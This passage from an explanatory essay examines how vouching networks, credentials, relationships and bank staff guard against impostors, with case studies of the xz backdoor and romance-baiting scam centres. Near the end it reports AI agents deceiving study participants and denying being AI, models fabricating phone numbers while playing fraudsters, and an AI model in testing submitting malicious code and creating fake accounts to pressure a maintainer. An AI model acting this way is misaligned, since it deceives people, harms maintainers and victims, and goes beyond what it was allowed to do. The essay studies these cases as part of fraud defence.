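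The kernel's rule is also practical for signers, because *Getting a kernel.org account* asks them to vouch for people they have worked with instead of checking identity papers. Someone who has reviewed a colleague's code for three years has good evidence that it has been the same person throughout. But an attacker can earn such a signature by doing useful work for long enough. The person behind the 2024 xz backdoor became a maintainer of that project this way.

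In *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1*, Kleine-König (2025) still told participants in a signing session at a May 2025 developers' conference in Nice to bring a passport. He also wanted to replace signatures that many developers had made on each other's keys years earlier with SHA-1, a method that GnuPG no longer considers secure. When the software stops counting those signatures, chains of trust break, and developers have to sign again even though they still know each other.

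### Vouch

Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, released *Vouch*, the newest network of this kind, in February 2026. It was a response to the flood of poor AI-written code that strangers were submitting to open-source projects, and it has little to do with proving anyone's name. Contributors used to have to understand a program before they could offer a plausible change to it, and that effort kept most unqualified people away. AI removed the effort, much as it did for cover letters on Freelancer.com.

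A project that uses Vouch keeps a text file listing the people it has vouched for and the people it has "denounced". Software checks the file when someone submits a change, and can automatically close submissions from anyone the project has not vouched for. Each project decides whom to vouch for. Newcomers to Hashimoto's own projects only have to introduce themselves and say how they would like to contribute, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*.

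At first, only people with permission to change a project's code could vouch, so a newcomer who got in could not vouch for others. This was a simple and effective limit on Sybils, because each one had to get past a maintainer separately. A later release lets a project name other people who may vouch. Maintainers still review the code either way, so a vouch only gets them to look at it.

A chatbot can write a friendly introduction in seconds, and someone denounced under one name can come back under another. Vouch probably works best against people who can't be bothered to introduce themselves, who may be most of the problem. Hashimoto labels it experimental and gives no figures on how many bad submissions it has stopped or how many good contributors it has turned away. The project got about 3,000 "stars" on GitHub in its first eleven days, which shows that many developers liked the idea.

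Hashimoto hopes that projects with shared values will read each other's lists automatically. That would spare honest contributors repeated introductions, but it would also let an impostor get in through the most careless project. If ten projects share their lists, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of vouching for a particular impostor, the impostor has a 40 per cent chance of getting into all ten.

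An outsider, rosslazer, has already started combining the lists. *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files* describes a program that collects every public list on GitHub and scores each person, giving more weight to vouches from popular projects. The plan was for projects to use these scores to approve contributors automatically. However, maintainers who vouched for someone to fix a typo presumably did not mean to recommend them to other projects.

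### Credentials for personhood and relationships

The Linux Foundation, which supports kernel development, wants to replace the kernel's PGP network with digital credentials. Its chief executive, Jim Zemlin, asked for a new system in October 2024. LF Decentralized Trust, the branch of the foundation that took this on, sees two faults in the PGP network. It lets everyone see who has signed whose key, and people like Ryabitsev have to maintain it by hand, which would be hard to repeat for hundreds of smaller projects.

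The new design has two main parts. A *personhood credential* shows that its holder is a real person and has only one such credential from that issuer. A *relationship credential* is a signed statement that two people exchange through software on their own devices. With the proofs of knowledge described earlier, the holder can prove facts about these credentials without revealing the details. *The Linux Kernel Trusts Your Code. Should It Trust You?*, from Affinidi, the company building much of the software, adds that a vouch expires after a set time and that the voucher can withdraw it.

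Personhood credentials address the Sybil problem directly, because an attacker who can get only one identity can't create others to vouch for it. The credentials do little to protect the finance clerk, because a fraudster could prove that they are a real person while claiming to be the managing director.

They also bring back the problems of enrolment. Somebody has to make sure each person gets only one credential, and Affinidi suggests an employer, a government or the Linux Foundation as the issuer. An employer that has hired a North Korean worker under a stolen American name would vouch for that name in good faith. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, tries to avoid relying on identity documents by scanning people's eyes. LF Decentralized Trust thinks any worldwide system with a biometric database invites a privacy disaster.

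A relationship credential could help the clerk more. It is the cryptographic key described earlier, with a better way of handing it over. If the clerk and the director had exchanged credentials in person, the director's phone could later prove that a payment request came from the device used in that exchange.

A relationship credential's value as evidence about someone depends on how the two people know each other. In February 2026 the developers tried the system with 200 people at a one-day conference in California. LF Decentralized Trust counted more than 650 new connections between people, while Affinidi counted 251 connections and 148 relationship credentials. Neither organization explains the difference. On either count, the trial showed that beginners could use the app, but it did not test whether they would notice an impostor. Many of them had presumably met only minutes before connecting,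 which would make their links far weaker than the ones SybilGuard assumes and closer to signatures from a key-signing party.

The developers planned to have a version ready for kernel maintainers to review at a meeting in Prague on 8 October 2026. At a conference there the day before, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026), in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, were due to demonstrate a complete system that they described as ready for kernel.org to adopt. All three work for organisations that promote the system. Kernel.org does not appear to have announced a decision to adopt it, and its instructions for new accounts still ask for PGP signatures. Glenn Gore, Affinidi's chief executive, says of the system's effect on software attacks that "it just raises the cost".

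### Privacy and exclusion

A public web of trust is useful to fraudsters. PGP keys usually contain names and email addresses, and the signatures on them show who has met whom. The Indiana University experiment showed how much a friend's name helps an impostor, who can use a public list of signatures to choose which friends to imitate.

Relationship credentials are meant to fix this by using a separate identifier for each relationship, so that outsiders cannot piece together the whole network. But some defences against Sybils require data on the whole network, such as Levien's method, which works only if the software has every certificate. SybilGuard requires members to know only their own friends, so it can combine privacy with protection from Sybils, but it needs long routes and sets a looser limit. Vouch gives up privacy, since its lists are usually public and can include the reason for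 denouncing someone. A person whom one maintainer has denounced unfairly may be shut out of other projects too.

Newcomers are most likely to be left out. A talented programmer in a small town may know nobody in the network and have no money to travel to a conference. The kernel's developers have a map of members willing to sign keys in person, and they accept video calls, but only from applicants the signers already know. Most contributors don't need a kernel.org account, so a newcomer can usually become known by contributing code for a while. A bank or an employer could hardly ask people to work unpaid for a year before accepting their identity.

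Automatic systems can wrongly reject honest people at scale. In simulations, SybilGuard rejected a few per cent of honest members. In a network of a million, 2 per cent would be 20,000 people, and those with few friends in the network are the most likely to be rejected. Levien's method could leave out some of the same people, since a newcomer far from the founders depends on whatever trust is left over. One remedy is to let a rejected person ask a human member to vouch for them directly, though an impostor could ask too.

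## Impostors who build the relationship first

An impostor who does useful work alongside a group for a year or two can usually find someone to vouch for them, just as an honest newcomer can. Suppose the building firm starts buying roof tiles from a new supplier, whose account manager, Helen, deals with the clerk for eight months. The tiles arrive on time, the invoices are correct, and Helen asks how the clerk's holiday went. In the ninth month she asks for a £40,000 deposit on a large order and disappears with it. Her name and company were fake, and she had been buying the tiles from a wholesaler.

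Helen didn't copy anyone, so the checks that expose a cloned director don't expose her. If the clerk calls the number on file, she answers. She can also answer questions about their past conversations and give any code word they agreed on. She passes because these checks test only whether she is the person the clerk has been dealing with.

### From the first message to the request

The criminals who do this most systematically work in scam centres in Southeast Asia. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficked workers who had escaped, along with five victims. The centres specialise in romance-baiting, in which a fraudster befriends or courts someone online and then steers them into a fake investment. A typical case goes like this:

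1. **Approach.** Workers send large numbers of "wrong number" texts and dating-app messages, often from accounts they set up with identities that cost $70 to $100 each. They soon ask about the target's job, family and investments, and drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts.
2. **Kindness.** For weeks or months, a worker sends friendly messages every day, takes an interest in the target's life and shares invented confidences.
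3. **Growing reliance.** The new friend mentions some success with investments and offers to help. Senior staff then take over the conversation. The victim puts a little money into a fake trading site, sees a profit, and can often withdraw real money.
4. **Request.** The senior staff press for larger sums. If the victim tries to withdraw these, they invent fees and frozen accounts.

The criminals may then defraud the same victim again, which is the last stage of the psychologist Monica Whitty's model of romance fraud. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) uses this model to sort messages. The FBI put losses to schemes of this kind at over $5.8 billion in 2024, according to *Anansi* (2026).

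The small withdrawal in the third stage is a costly signal, since the fraudsters hand over real money. It misleads people because the cost is too small: a gang that lets someone withdraw $300 in the hope of taking $50,000 has spent 0.6 per cent of that sum. Helen's eight months of good tiles served the same purpose, and cost her even less because the firm paid for them.

### Why months of effort limited the number of victims

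A worker who spends 15 minutes a day on each target can talk to 48 people in a twelve-hour shift. If each relationship takes two months, that comes to 288 people a year. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the staff worked on finding targets and gaining their trust.

All this labour protected people who had little to steal. Suppose a worker costs the gang $20 a day, so that two months of conversation costs about $25 per target, and one target in a hundred eventually pays. The gang then spends $2,500 for each target who pays, and loses money if it pursues people who would pay less than that. These figures are invented, but the centres' habit of dropping poorer targets early suggests that they make a similar calculation.

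The work of building a relationship is an even bigger obstacle when a fraud depends on one particular victim, because the impostor cannot make up for a failure with hundreds of other attempts. Even so, one impostor spent more than two years on a single software project.

### The xz backdoor

The project was xz, a free set of tools for compressing files. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, used it. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, had worked on it since 2005 as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox, a programmer at Google, reconstructed the attack from public emails and code changes in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

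On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the xz project a small, harmless change. For two years, the impostor was a good colleague and sent more changes, which still look fine in retrospect. Jia Tan eventually wrote over 500 changes for various projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). *Beneath the Mask* (2025) notes that most of what Jia Tan contributed to xz was still in its code in 2025.

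In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's changes were taking too long to merge. Collin had already accepted four of them. A month later, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether a related program still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for being slow, and later explained that he had long-term mental health problems. Ens replied that he was sorry to hear it, but "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. Kumar asked why Jia Tan could not simply approve the changes.

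Kumar and Ens were probably false accounts, since their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Vouching networks call such accounts Sybils, although these two hardly needed to vouch for Jia Tan. They made Collin feel that he was failing people, and Jia Tan was a capable volunteer who was there to help. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". By the end of December, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published their first xz release.

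The attack itself began on 23 February 2024, when Jia Tan added files that supposedly tested how xz handled compressed data. The files contained hidden malicious code, but nobody was likely to read them closely because even genuine test files of this kind look like gibberish. The next day, Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 as an archive for Linux distributors to download, with an altered build script that was missing from the project's public code. When a distributor built xz from the archive, the script put the hidden code into the finished program. On some common versions of Linux, this created a backdoor that let the attacker run any command on a machine over the internet without logging in.

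Jia Tan also pressed Fedora and Ubuntu to adopt the new version. An account called Hans Jansen did the same at Debian, backed by several more email addresses with no other history.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor largely by luck. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he wrote that he had noticed remote logins using a lot of processing power on a test version of Debian, and a tool for finding memory errors reporting problems in xz. He investigated and told the public on 29 March, five weeks after the release. By then, the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora.

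### Which checks would have caught Jia Tan

Most ways of checking a person would have failed, because Collin had an accurate picture of everything Jia Tan had done up to February 2024.

| Check | Would it have stopped the backdoor? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature on the release | No | Jia Tan had the project's signing key |
| Callback | No | The same Jia Tan would have replied |
| Vouch from a close colleague | No | Collin would honestly have given one |
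| Searching for the complainers' other activity | Perhaps | It might have freed Collin from the pressure to hand over control |
| Automated tests | Nearly | One raised errors, which Jia Tan explained away |
| Comparing the release with the public code | Yes, if done carefully | The altered build script was only in the release |
| Approval by a second person | Only if that person inspected the release | Jia Tan could publish alone |

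Within an hour of Freund's announcement, Anthony Liguori (2024) wrote that even older releases from the project's website were suspect because the attacker clearly had the signing key. Checking the signature could not expose the attack, since the release really did come from the maintainer, who was the attacker.

Vouching would probably have spread the damage. On 20 March 2024, Collin sent the Linux kernel developers a change that listed Jia Tan alongside him as a maintainer of the kernel's copy of the xz code. Cox sees no sign that Collin meant any harm. Collin was passing on trust that he thought Jia Tan had earned, and a list of approved contributors like Vouch's, or the relationship credentials planned for the kernel, would have recorded that trust correctly.

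A passport check might have deterred an attacker who wanted to stay anonymous. But the volunteers at Debian's signing party had trouble judging foreign identity documents, and an attacker with a government's help could have shown a genuine passport in a false name. Many observers suspect a government was behind the attack because of the patience it required, though nobody has proved it.

Suspicious behaviour is also harder to spot at the time than it looks in hindsight. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) traces how Jia Tan took on code review, the website and dealings with users, and concludes that this pattern remains difficult to distinguish from that of an enthusiastic genuine contributor. Flagging every newcomer who becomes very helpful would drive away the people whom tired maintainers most need.

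The checks most likely to catch the xz attack were those that examined the release itself, regardless of Jia Tan's reputation. Release archives often contain extra files for good reasons, so somebody would have had to compare the build script with its standard version. Arch Linux switched to building xz from the public code as soon as the attack came to light. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) proposes requiring two of three separate parties to approve a release. The proposal is theoretical and hasn't been tried on xz, where it would have been hard to staff because Collin had trouble finding even one helper. A firm with several staff can more easily require a second employee to look into Helen's company before any large deposit, which makes it matter less how much the clerk likes her.

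### How scam centres use AI

All 34 scam-centre insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT at work, mainly to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies from the chat history. Short video calls with a swapped face were also routine. But none described a centre that had automated the whole trust-building stage. They said trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to the models.

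That may be changing. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten AI models play a seller who offers free garden furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The same model played the buyer. The buyer paid in 61 per cent of 1,200 conversations, which cost at most $18 in total, or 1.5 cents each. One such conversation a day for two months would cost about 90 cents. At the earlier success rate of one in a hundred, a gang could then make money from victims who lose about $90 each, down from $2,500.

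This calculation is rough. Squire's buyers were simulated, and those who paid usually did so by the third turn. A two-month relationship costs more to run because the model has to keep rereading old messages. One model also refused to play the seller, and a few others sometimes refused or warned the buyer. Still, the cost could be many times higher and remain below that of a human worker.

Filters that look for harmful messages offer little protection against these impostors. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters on simulated scams. Meta's flagged 98 per cent of tax scams, but none of the three correctly identified any romance-baiting conversations, because each friendly message, like Jia Tan's early code, is harmless in itself.

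### Can software earn trust over time?

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether software could build trust. They told volunteers to expect a week of WhatsApp chats with two people, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of the two was an AI agent built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It waited before replying, split its messages into bursts, made small typing errors and went offline at night. On the last day, both partners asked each volunteer to install an app.

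Only 22 people finished the experiment, so the agent's higher success rate, 46 per cent against 18, amounts to about ten people against four. The agent recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, which may explain some of the gap. The human partners had six hours of training and lacked a professional scammer's experience. Installing a harmless app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

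The volunteers' behavior during the week is probably better evidence. They sent the agent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages and rated it more trustworthy. When it forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, a simple excuse was enough. Some asked whether it was an AI, and nearly all of them accepted its denial. The models were fairly old by today's standards (the newest dated from early 2025), so current ones should do better.

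A larger experiment suggests one reason for the agent's success. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 German students exchanged answers to personal questions with an unseen partner for 15 minutes. Either a person or an AI had written the partner's answers in advance. When students believed their partner was human, they felt closer to AI partners than to human ones if the questions were emotional, but there was no clear difference for small talk. The AI's answers revealed more about its supposed feelings and relationships, and students felt closer to partners who revealed more.

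Between people, sharing a painful memory is a credible sign of trust partly because the person sharing it risks embarrassment or betrayal. An AI that invents the memory risks nothing. Students in this experiment still felt close to the AI, although it could not adapt to what they had written.

Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happens over months. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on longer contact. In that study, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and researchers varied how strongly it tried to build a relationship. At first, people found the friendlier versions much more engaging than the colder ones, but this advantage shrank by 62 per cent over the month. Their sense that the AI understood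 them also declined. Yet they became sadder about saying goodbye, especially in the last week.

If this carries over to fraud, a victim may grow bored with an online friend and still find it hard to end the friendship, which would help the fraudster. However, these participants knew they were talking to an AI, and it never asked them for money. With a partner they believed was human, they might have stayed interested longer or become suspicious sooner.

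An AI agent can also pressure a maintainer as Kumar and Ens did. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported in October that during a July test with safeguards switched off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the model's attempt lasted 34 hours, whereas Jia Tan's took over two years.

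### Meeting in person

Software can now keep up eight months of messages with little effort, but some ways of getting to know someone are still hard to fake, most obviously meeting face to face.

A scam centre in Myanmar can't easily send a fake investor to meet a victim in Leeds, and meeting a thousand victims would be even harder. The visitor would have to match the photographs and remember months of messages written by other people or a chatbot. A video call is a poor substitute for meeting in person because the centres already use face swaps and stand-ins on calls. An online friend who always has a reason not to meet therefore deserves suspicion, although honest people may also be unable to travel, and meeting a stranger can be dangerous.

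An impostor with enough money and patience can pass this test too. Mark Kennedy, a British police officer, lived among environmental activists for about seven years as "Mark Stone". He went to their protests, made close friends and had long relationships. His friends discovered who he was only after, in 2010, his girlfriend found a passport in his real name.

Keeping Kennedy undercover reportedly cost about £250,000 a year. Few fraudsters would spend that much on one target, though the €95 million that left Fideuram would have covered it many times over. Knowing people in person protects a family or a small firm well, but it is weaker protection for anyone who controls very large payments or software that runs on millions of machines.

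Meeting someone once is also much weaker evidence than working with them side by side. Helen could have come to the office with a box of biscuits and a sample tile. The clerk would have learned what she looked like, which might have helped the police later, but not whether her company was real. A visit to the company's warehouse would have been a better test.

### Friends who met the person separately

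Suppose three of the clerk's friends know Helen. If they met her independently, and an impostor has a 10 per cent chance of winning over each of them, the chance of winning over all three is 0.1 per cent. But if she befriended one, who introduced her to the others, and they accepted her on his word, the chance is still close to 10 per cent. The clerk needs to ask each friend how they met her, because the two cases otherwise look the same.

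Online, an attacker can fairly easily create the appearance of independence. Securelist, a site run by the security company Kaspersky, notes that Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens seemed to be a Singaporean, an Indian and a German with nothing in common but an interest in xz. An AI agent could also approach each of the clerk's friends separately over several months, using a different pretext each time. The friends would then truthfully say that they had met Helen in different ways. Mutual friends are better evidence if at least one knew her in a setting she could not have arranged for the purpose, such as a school or a previous job.

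It helps to check what people say. In Squire's experiment, the most cautious buyers wanted evidence that the seller could be found, such as a full name or a phone number, and only 21 per cent of them paid when the seller went along with the scam. But in 16 of these conversations, the model Kimi made up a phone number, and all 16 buyers paid. The buyers could only chat, so they couldn't ring the number. A clerk who hears that Helen used to work for a rival supplier can ring that supplier to check.

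Even several friends who have all known a person for years may be wrong about whether that person is honest, as when a genuine member of a close community commits fraud.

### Friendships older than cheap AI

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a long, fluent and personal correspondence almost always took a person's time, so a relationship already well established by then is unlikely to be the work of a chatbot. The clerk's six-year relationship with the director was well established by that date.

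The test rules out only deception that takes little effort. Jia Tan's first contribution came a year before ChatGPT, and Kennedy's work as Mark Stone began in 2003. A criminal can also take over an old relationship by stealing or buying a ten-year-old social media account with all its messages. Old posts and photographs on a stranger's profile prove even less, since AI can produce a plausible past in minutes. The useful evidence is what the clerk remembers or has kept, such as emails in the firm's own archive, because the impostor cannot easily add to it.

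Even an old friendship does not show who is calling tonight in the friend's voice, so the clerk still needs to call back.

Evidence from relationships that predate ChatGPT will also become scarcer. Someone who starts work in 2026 at the age of 20 was 16 when ChatGPT came out and has no colleagues from before then. People who have moved to a new country may have old friends, but none that the local bank or employer knows. If institutions gave much weight to old acquaintance, they would turn these people away for being young or new. Meeting in person is a fairer test because they can start doing it now.

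## Trading communities and banks that know their customers

In New York's diamond trade, a dealer may let another take a valuable stone on a promise to pay in thirty or sixty days. They close the deal with a handshake and the words *mazel u'broche*, "luck and blessing". *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) described how this worked at the city's Diamond Dealers Club, which then had 2,000 members. They almost never sued each other, and few broke their promises.

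### Why members keep their word

A dealer who cheats gains once and then loses the business that other dealers would have brought. Honesty pays as long as

*gain from cheating ≤ yearly profit from future dealings × d ÷ (1 − d)*

where *d* is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year. Suppose a dealer earns $50,000 a year in the trade and has a discount factor of 0.9. Next year's profit is worth $45,000 today, the following year's $40,500, and so on, and the whole series adds up to $450,000. This dealer has no reason to run off with a $100,000 stone but might be tempted by a parcel worth $600,000. Bernstein notes that dealers usually sell the largest stones at public auction, partly for this reason. A dealer who plans to retire after next year has only $45,000 to lose, so old friends should be a little more careful around then.

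The threat of losing business is much bigger when trading partners share news of cheating. If the $50,000 comes equally from ten partners and only the cheated one finds out, the dealer loses future business worth $45,000. If all ten find out and stop dealing, the loss is $450,000.

The club makes sure that they find out. Members must take disputes to the club's arbitrators, who hear roughly 150 complaints a year. Most of these end in a settlement. The club keeps the result secret if the loser pays promptly. If the loser hasn't paid within ten working days, the club posts the dealer's picture on its wall and tells the other diamond exchanges, or bourses, around the world. It can also suspend or expel the member.

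Gossip can also ruin an honest dealer, so the club punishes false accusations. One dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it. The arbitrators ordered the accuser to apologize publicly and donate $50,000 to charity.

Dealers don't rely on reputation where cheating would be hard to notice. A broker might tell a seller that the buyer had offered $400 a carat when the real offer was $500, and keep the difference. To prevent this, the buyer seals the stone in an envelope, writes the offer on it and signs across the seal.

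### The Maghribi traders

The best-known and most disputed historical example of such a community is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Egypt who sent pepper to an agent in Sicily could not see what price it fetched. In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, Greif (1993) argued that agents stayed honest because the traders formed a "coalition", in which an agent who cheated one merchant could expect to lose work from the others.

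Greif argues that even merchants who had lost nothing joined in the punishment out of self-interest. An agent with a bad reputation has little future business to lose, so he is more likely to cheat his next employer. The same reasoning counts against honest outsiders, who cannot expect much work from the group and so have less reason to protect their reputation within it.

Edwards and Ogilvie rejected this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They argued that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with their agents. They accepted that some traders had a network of trusted associates who helped keep agents honest, but found that the network had no clear membership and did not exclude outsiders.

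Much of the argument is about how to read a few letters from a synagogue in old Cairo. In one, Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, complains of the damage done by a rumour that he had embezzled a Maghribi elder's money. Edwards and Ogilvie took the word "court" in the letter to mean a court of law. In reply, *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) argues that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered, and that Abūn's real trouble was that his associates were ashamed to receive his letters.

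In another case, a merchant in Egypt accused his Tunisian agent, Yaḥyā, of keeping money from a sale. People who owed Yaḥyā money then held it back. Edwards and Ogilvie thought this was about debts to his father's estate, while Greif thought it was about the sale. After several unsuccessful appeals to a court, the accuser threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west". Yaḥyā had some protection because a communal leader remembered that the accuser had made false claims before.

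Greif also reports that about 15 per cent of the content of the traders' letters concerns other traders' conduct. By his count, at most 10 of the 550 or more agents and partners in the records were Muslims. In Genoa a century later, non-Genoese agents handled at least 18 per cent of the value that merchants sent abroad through agents. The gap is large, although the first figure counts people and the second measures value.

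The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. According to Greif, in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, his critics called the legal system the traders' main means of enforcement in 2008, but by 2012 thought there was too little evidence to judge its relative importance. Greif accepts that the traders used courts for various purposes. He seems right that an agent with a bad name lost business with people he hadn't cheated, and the network of associates that Edwards and Ogilvie describe would have had much the same effect. It is less certain that the group had a firm boundary or that its members could have managed without courts.

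### An impostor has no reputation to lose

All of this concerns whether a genuine member will behave honestly. Suppose an impostor poses as the diamond dealer with $450,000 of future business and takes a $100,000 stone on credit. The seller agrees because the real dealer would be foolish not to pay. But the impostor has no future in the trade, so the right-hand side of the condition is zero and any theft is worthwhile. The seller then complains about the real dealer, who has to clear their name. An impostor can steal more by posing as a member with a better reputation.

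A trading community therefore needs some way to recognise its members. The Diamond Dealers Club requires applicants to have worked in the industry for at least two years, and it displays each applicant's picture for ten days so that members can object. New members then spend two years on probation. These rules test character, but they also give many people the chance to learn the new member's face.

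A visiting dealer needs an introduction from a member, who accepts full financial responsibility for what the visitor does on the premises. In return, the member earns 1 per cent of every deal the visitor makes there. If the visitor bought $1 million of goods on credit, the member would earn $10,000 but could owe the full million, so the introduction would lose money on average if the chance of complete default were above 1 per cent. This is a form of social collateral that the member is paid to provide, and the liability gives the member a good reason to check who the visitor is.

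These checks keep out honest people too. The club often has a waiting list, although it admits members' widows automatically and has easier rules for members' children. A newcomer cannot easily make up for a missing reputation by offering a written contract, because a lawsuit in New York could take three years and a dealer short of cash might go bankrupt before it ended.

### Relationship and private banking

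In relationship banking, a bank relies on what it has learned about a customer over years of dealings, as well as on documents and credit scores. Bernstein's example from the diamond district is the Merchants Bank of New York, whose gem experts took part in the daily life of the trade and heard which dealers paid their debts. One of the bank's officers said it considered character most important in deciding whether to lend.

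Wealthy clients of private banks usually have a named banker, who may know that a client is selling a house or spends August on a boat, and may notice when a request doesn't fit. Only a small share of bank customers get this service, because few accounts earn the bank enough to cover its cost.

*The New York Times* reported in 2023 that Clive Kabatznik, an investor in Florida, had phoned his representative at Bank of America about a large transfer he was planning. Someone then called her with a synthetic version of his voice and tried to get her to send money elsewhere. She became suspicious and didn't send it, but she also stopped answering the real Kabatznik. Restoring contact took about ten days and a visit to her office.

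The visit solved a problem that more phone calls could not, because she no longer trusted his voice. A callback to a number on file might have solved it the same day.

Close relationships can also make a bank easier to defraud. A private client expects quick service and few questions, and a banker who might lose the account has a reason to oblige. Fideuram is a private bank, and its chairman's acquaintance with a lawyer helped the impostors.

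### What branch staff notice

Staff at an ordinary branch can often see that something is wrong, even if they don't know the customer by name. AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, describes a woman in her sixties who came into a bank in Columbus, Ohio, to withdraw $15,000 in cash. She said the money was for a boat, but she couldn't tell the manager, India Pitts, anything about it, and she had left her phone in the car.

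Pitts took her into an office and talked with her for 20 minutes. The woman eventually explained that a county sheriff had phoned to say she would be arrested for missing jury duty unless she paid a bond at a cryptocurrency machine. When she fetched the phone, the supposed sheriff had been on hold for 40 minutes. She was not completely convinced that the call was a scam until she visited a police station.

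An identity check would not have helped, because the woman was the genuine account holder. Pitts succeeded because she questioned the reason for the withdrawal and could see how upset the customer was. She also recognised that the request was unusual for this customer, which a bank can tell from its records as well as from knowing the customer personally.

Pitts had taken BankSafe, an online course in which bank staff play a teller dealing with at-risk customers. AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019) presents the results of a six-month trial that AARP ran with Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology. The researchers studied 1,816 employees at nearly 500 branches of 82 banks and credit unions in 11 states, comparing staff who took the course with a control group.

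| Six-month result | Took BankSafe | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Money kept in customers' accounts | $900,915 | $54,384 |
| Money saved per employee | $865 | $70 |
| Improvement in test scores | 133% | 33% |

The trained employees also reported more than four times as many suspected cases. AARP says they saved 16 times as much money in total, but the 12-fold difference per employee is a fairer comparison because the trained group appears to have been larger. Dividing total savings by savings per employee implies about 1,040 trained employees and 780 in the control group.

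The difference is impressive, but AARP does not explain how employees ended up in each group. If keener branches chose the training, they might have stopped more theft anyway. A few large cases could also account for much of the difference, because the control group's savings averaged only $70 each. AARP both created the course and helped to run the trial.

The trial also covered much more than impersonation. Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report* defines financial exploitation as the improper use of someone's resources by means such as deceit, coercion, fraud or undue influence. This would include a son pressuring his mother into emptying her savings. According to American Banker's *Banks get help from AARP to spot elder abuse*, family members commit 60 per cent of elder abuse. The trial supports training branch staff to ask questions, but it cannot show how many impersonation frauds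 they stop, or whether they do better with customers they know.

Irish bank staff report similar suspicions. Phelan, O'Donnell and McCarthy (2019), in *Safeguarding Older People from Financial Abuse*, surveyed 898 employees of five banks, and two-thirds had at some point suspected that someone was financially abusing a customer.

In Britain, a scheme called the Banking Protocol lets bank staff call the police to their branch. UK Finance credits it with 12,034 emergency calls, 136 arrests and £58.8 million in prevented losses in 2025, or about £4,900 per call. In one case, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came in for another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who had followed the customers to the bank and were waiting outside in a van. The scheme covers many kinds of fraud. Most payments never pass through a branch, and the scheme's savings are small compared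 with the £1.28 billion that criminals stole that year.

### Do smaller banks lose less to impostors?

A bank with a few thousand customers may recognise them better than a bank with millions. No published figures appear to compare impersonation losses at small and large banks, or at credit unions and commercial banks. The nearest evidence covers all kinds of scams and shows no clear advantage for smaller banks.

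*Scam prevention, detection and response by the four major banks* (2023), a report by Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, found that the country's four biggest banks stopped about 13 per cent of the scam payments their customers tried to make in the year to June 2022. ASIC's *Anti-scam practices of banks outside the four major banks* (2024) put the figure at 19 per cent by value for a group of smaller banks, but that was for the following year. By early 2024 the big banks had reached 24 per cent.

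The smaller banks varied widely. Only two of the 15 could hold a suspicious payment on every channel, such as the branch, the website and the app. In the six that ASIC examined closely, management's interest in the problem seemed to matter more than the bank's size. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that only 11 of the 15 could supply usable figures.

British data point to a different weakness. The Payment Systems Regulator, or PSR (2026), published figures for the 14 largest banking groups and for 11 smaller firms, which it chose because their accounts receive a disproportionate share of scam payments. These 11 firms therefore don't represent small banks in general. Some small firms also operate entirely online and may never meet a customer, so being small helps only if staff know their customers.

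Researchers could settle the question if banks reported attempted and successful impersonation frauds separately. They could then compare customers who have a named banker with similar customers who don't. They would have to allow for wealth, because criminals presumably put more effort into imitating rich people.

### When the fraudster is a member

Affinity fraud is investment fraud that exploits the trust within a group, such as a church, an ethnic community or a profession. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warns that the fraudsters often belong to the group or pretend to. They also recruit respected members, who may honestly believe in the investment, to recommend it to others. Better membership checks might expose a fraudster who only pretends to belong, but they don't help against one who is a real member.

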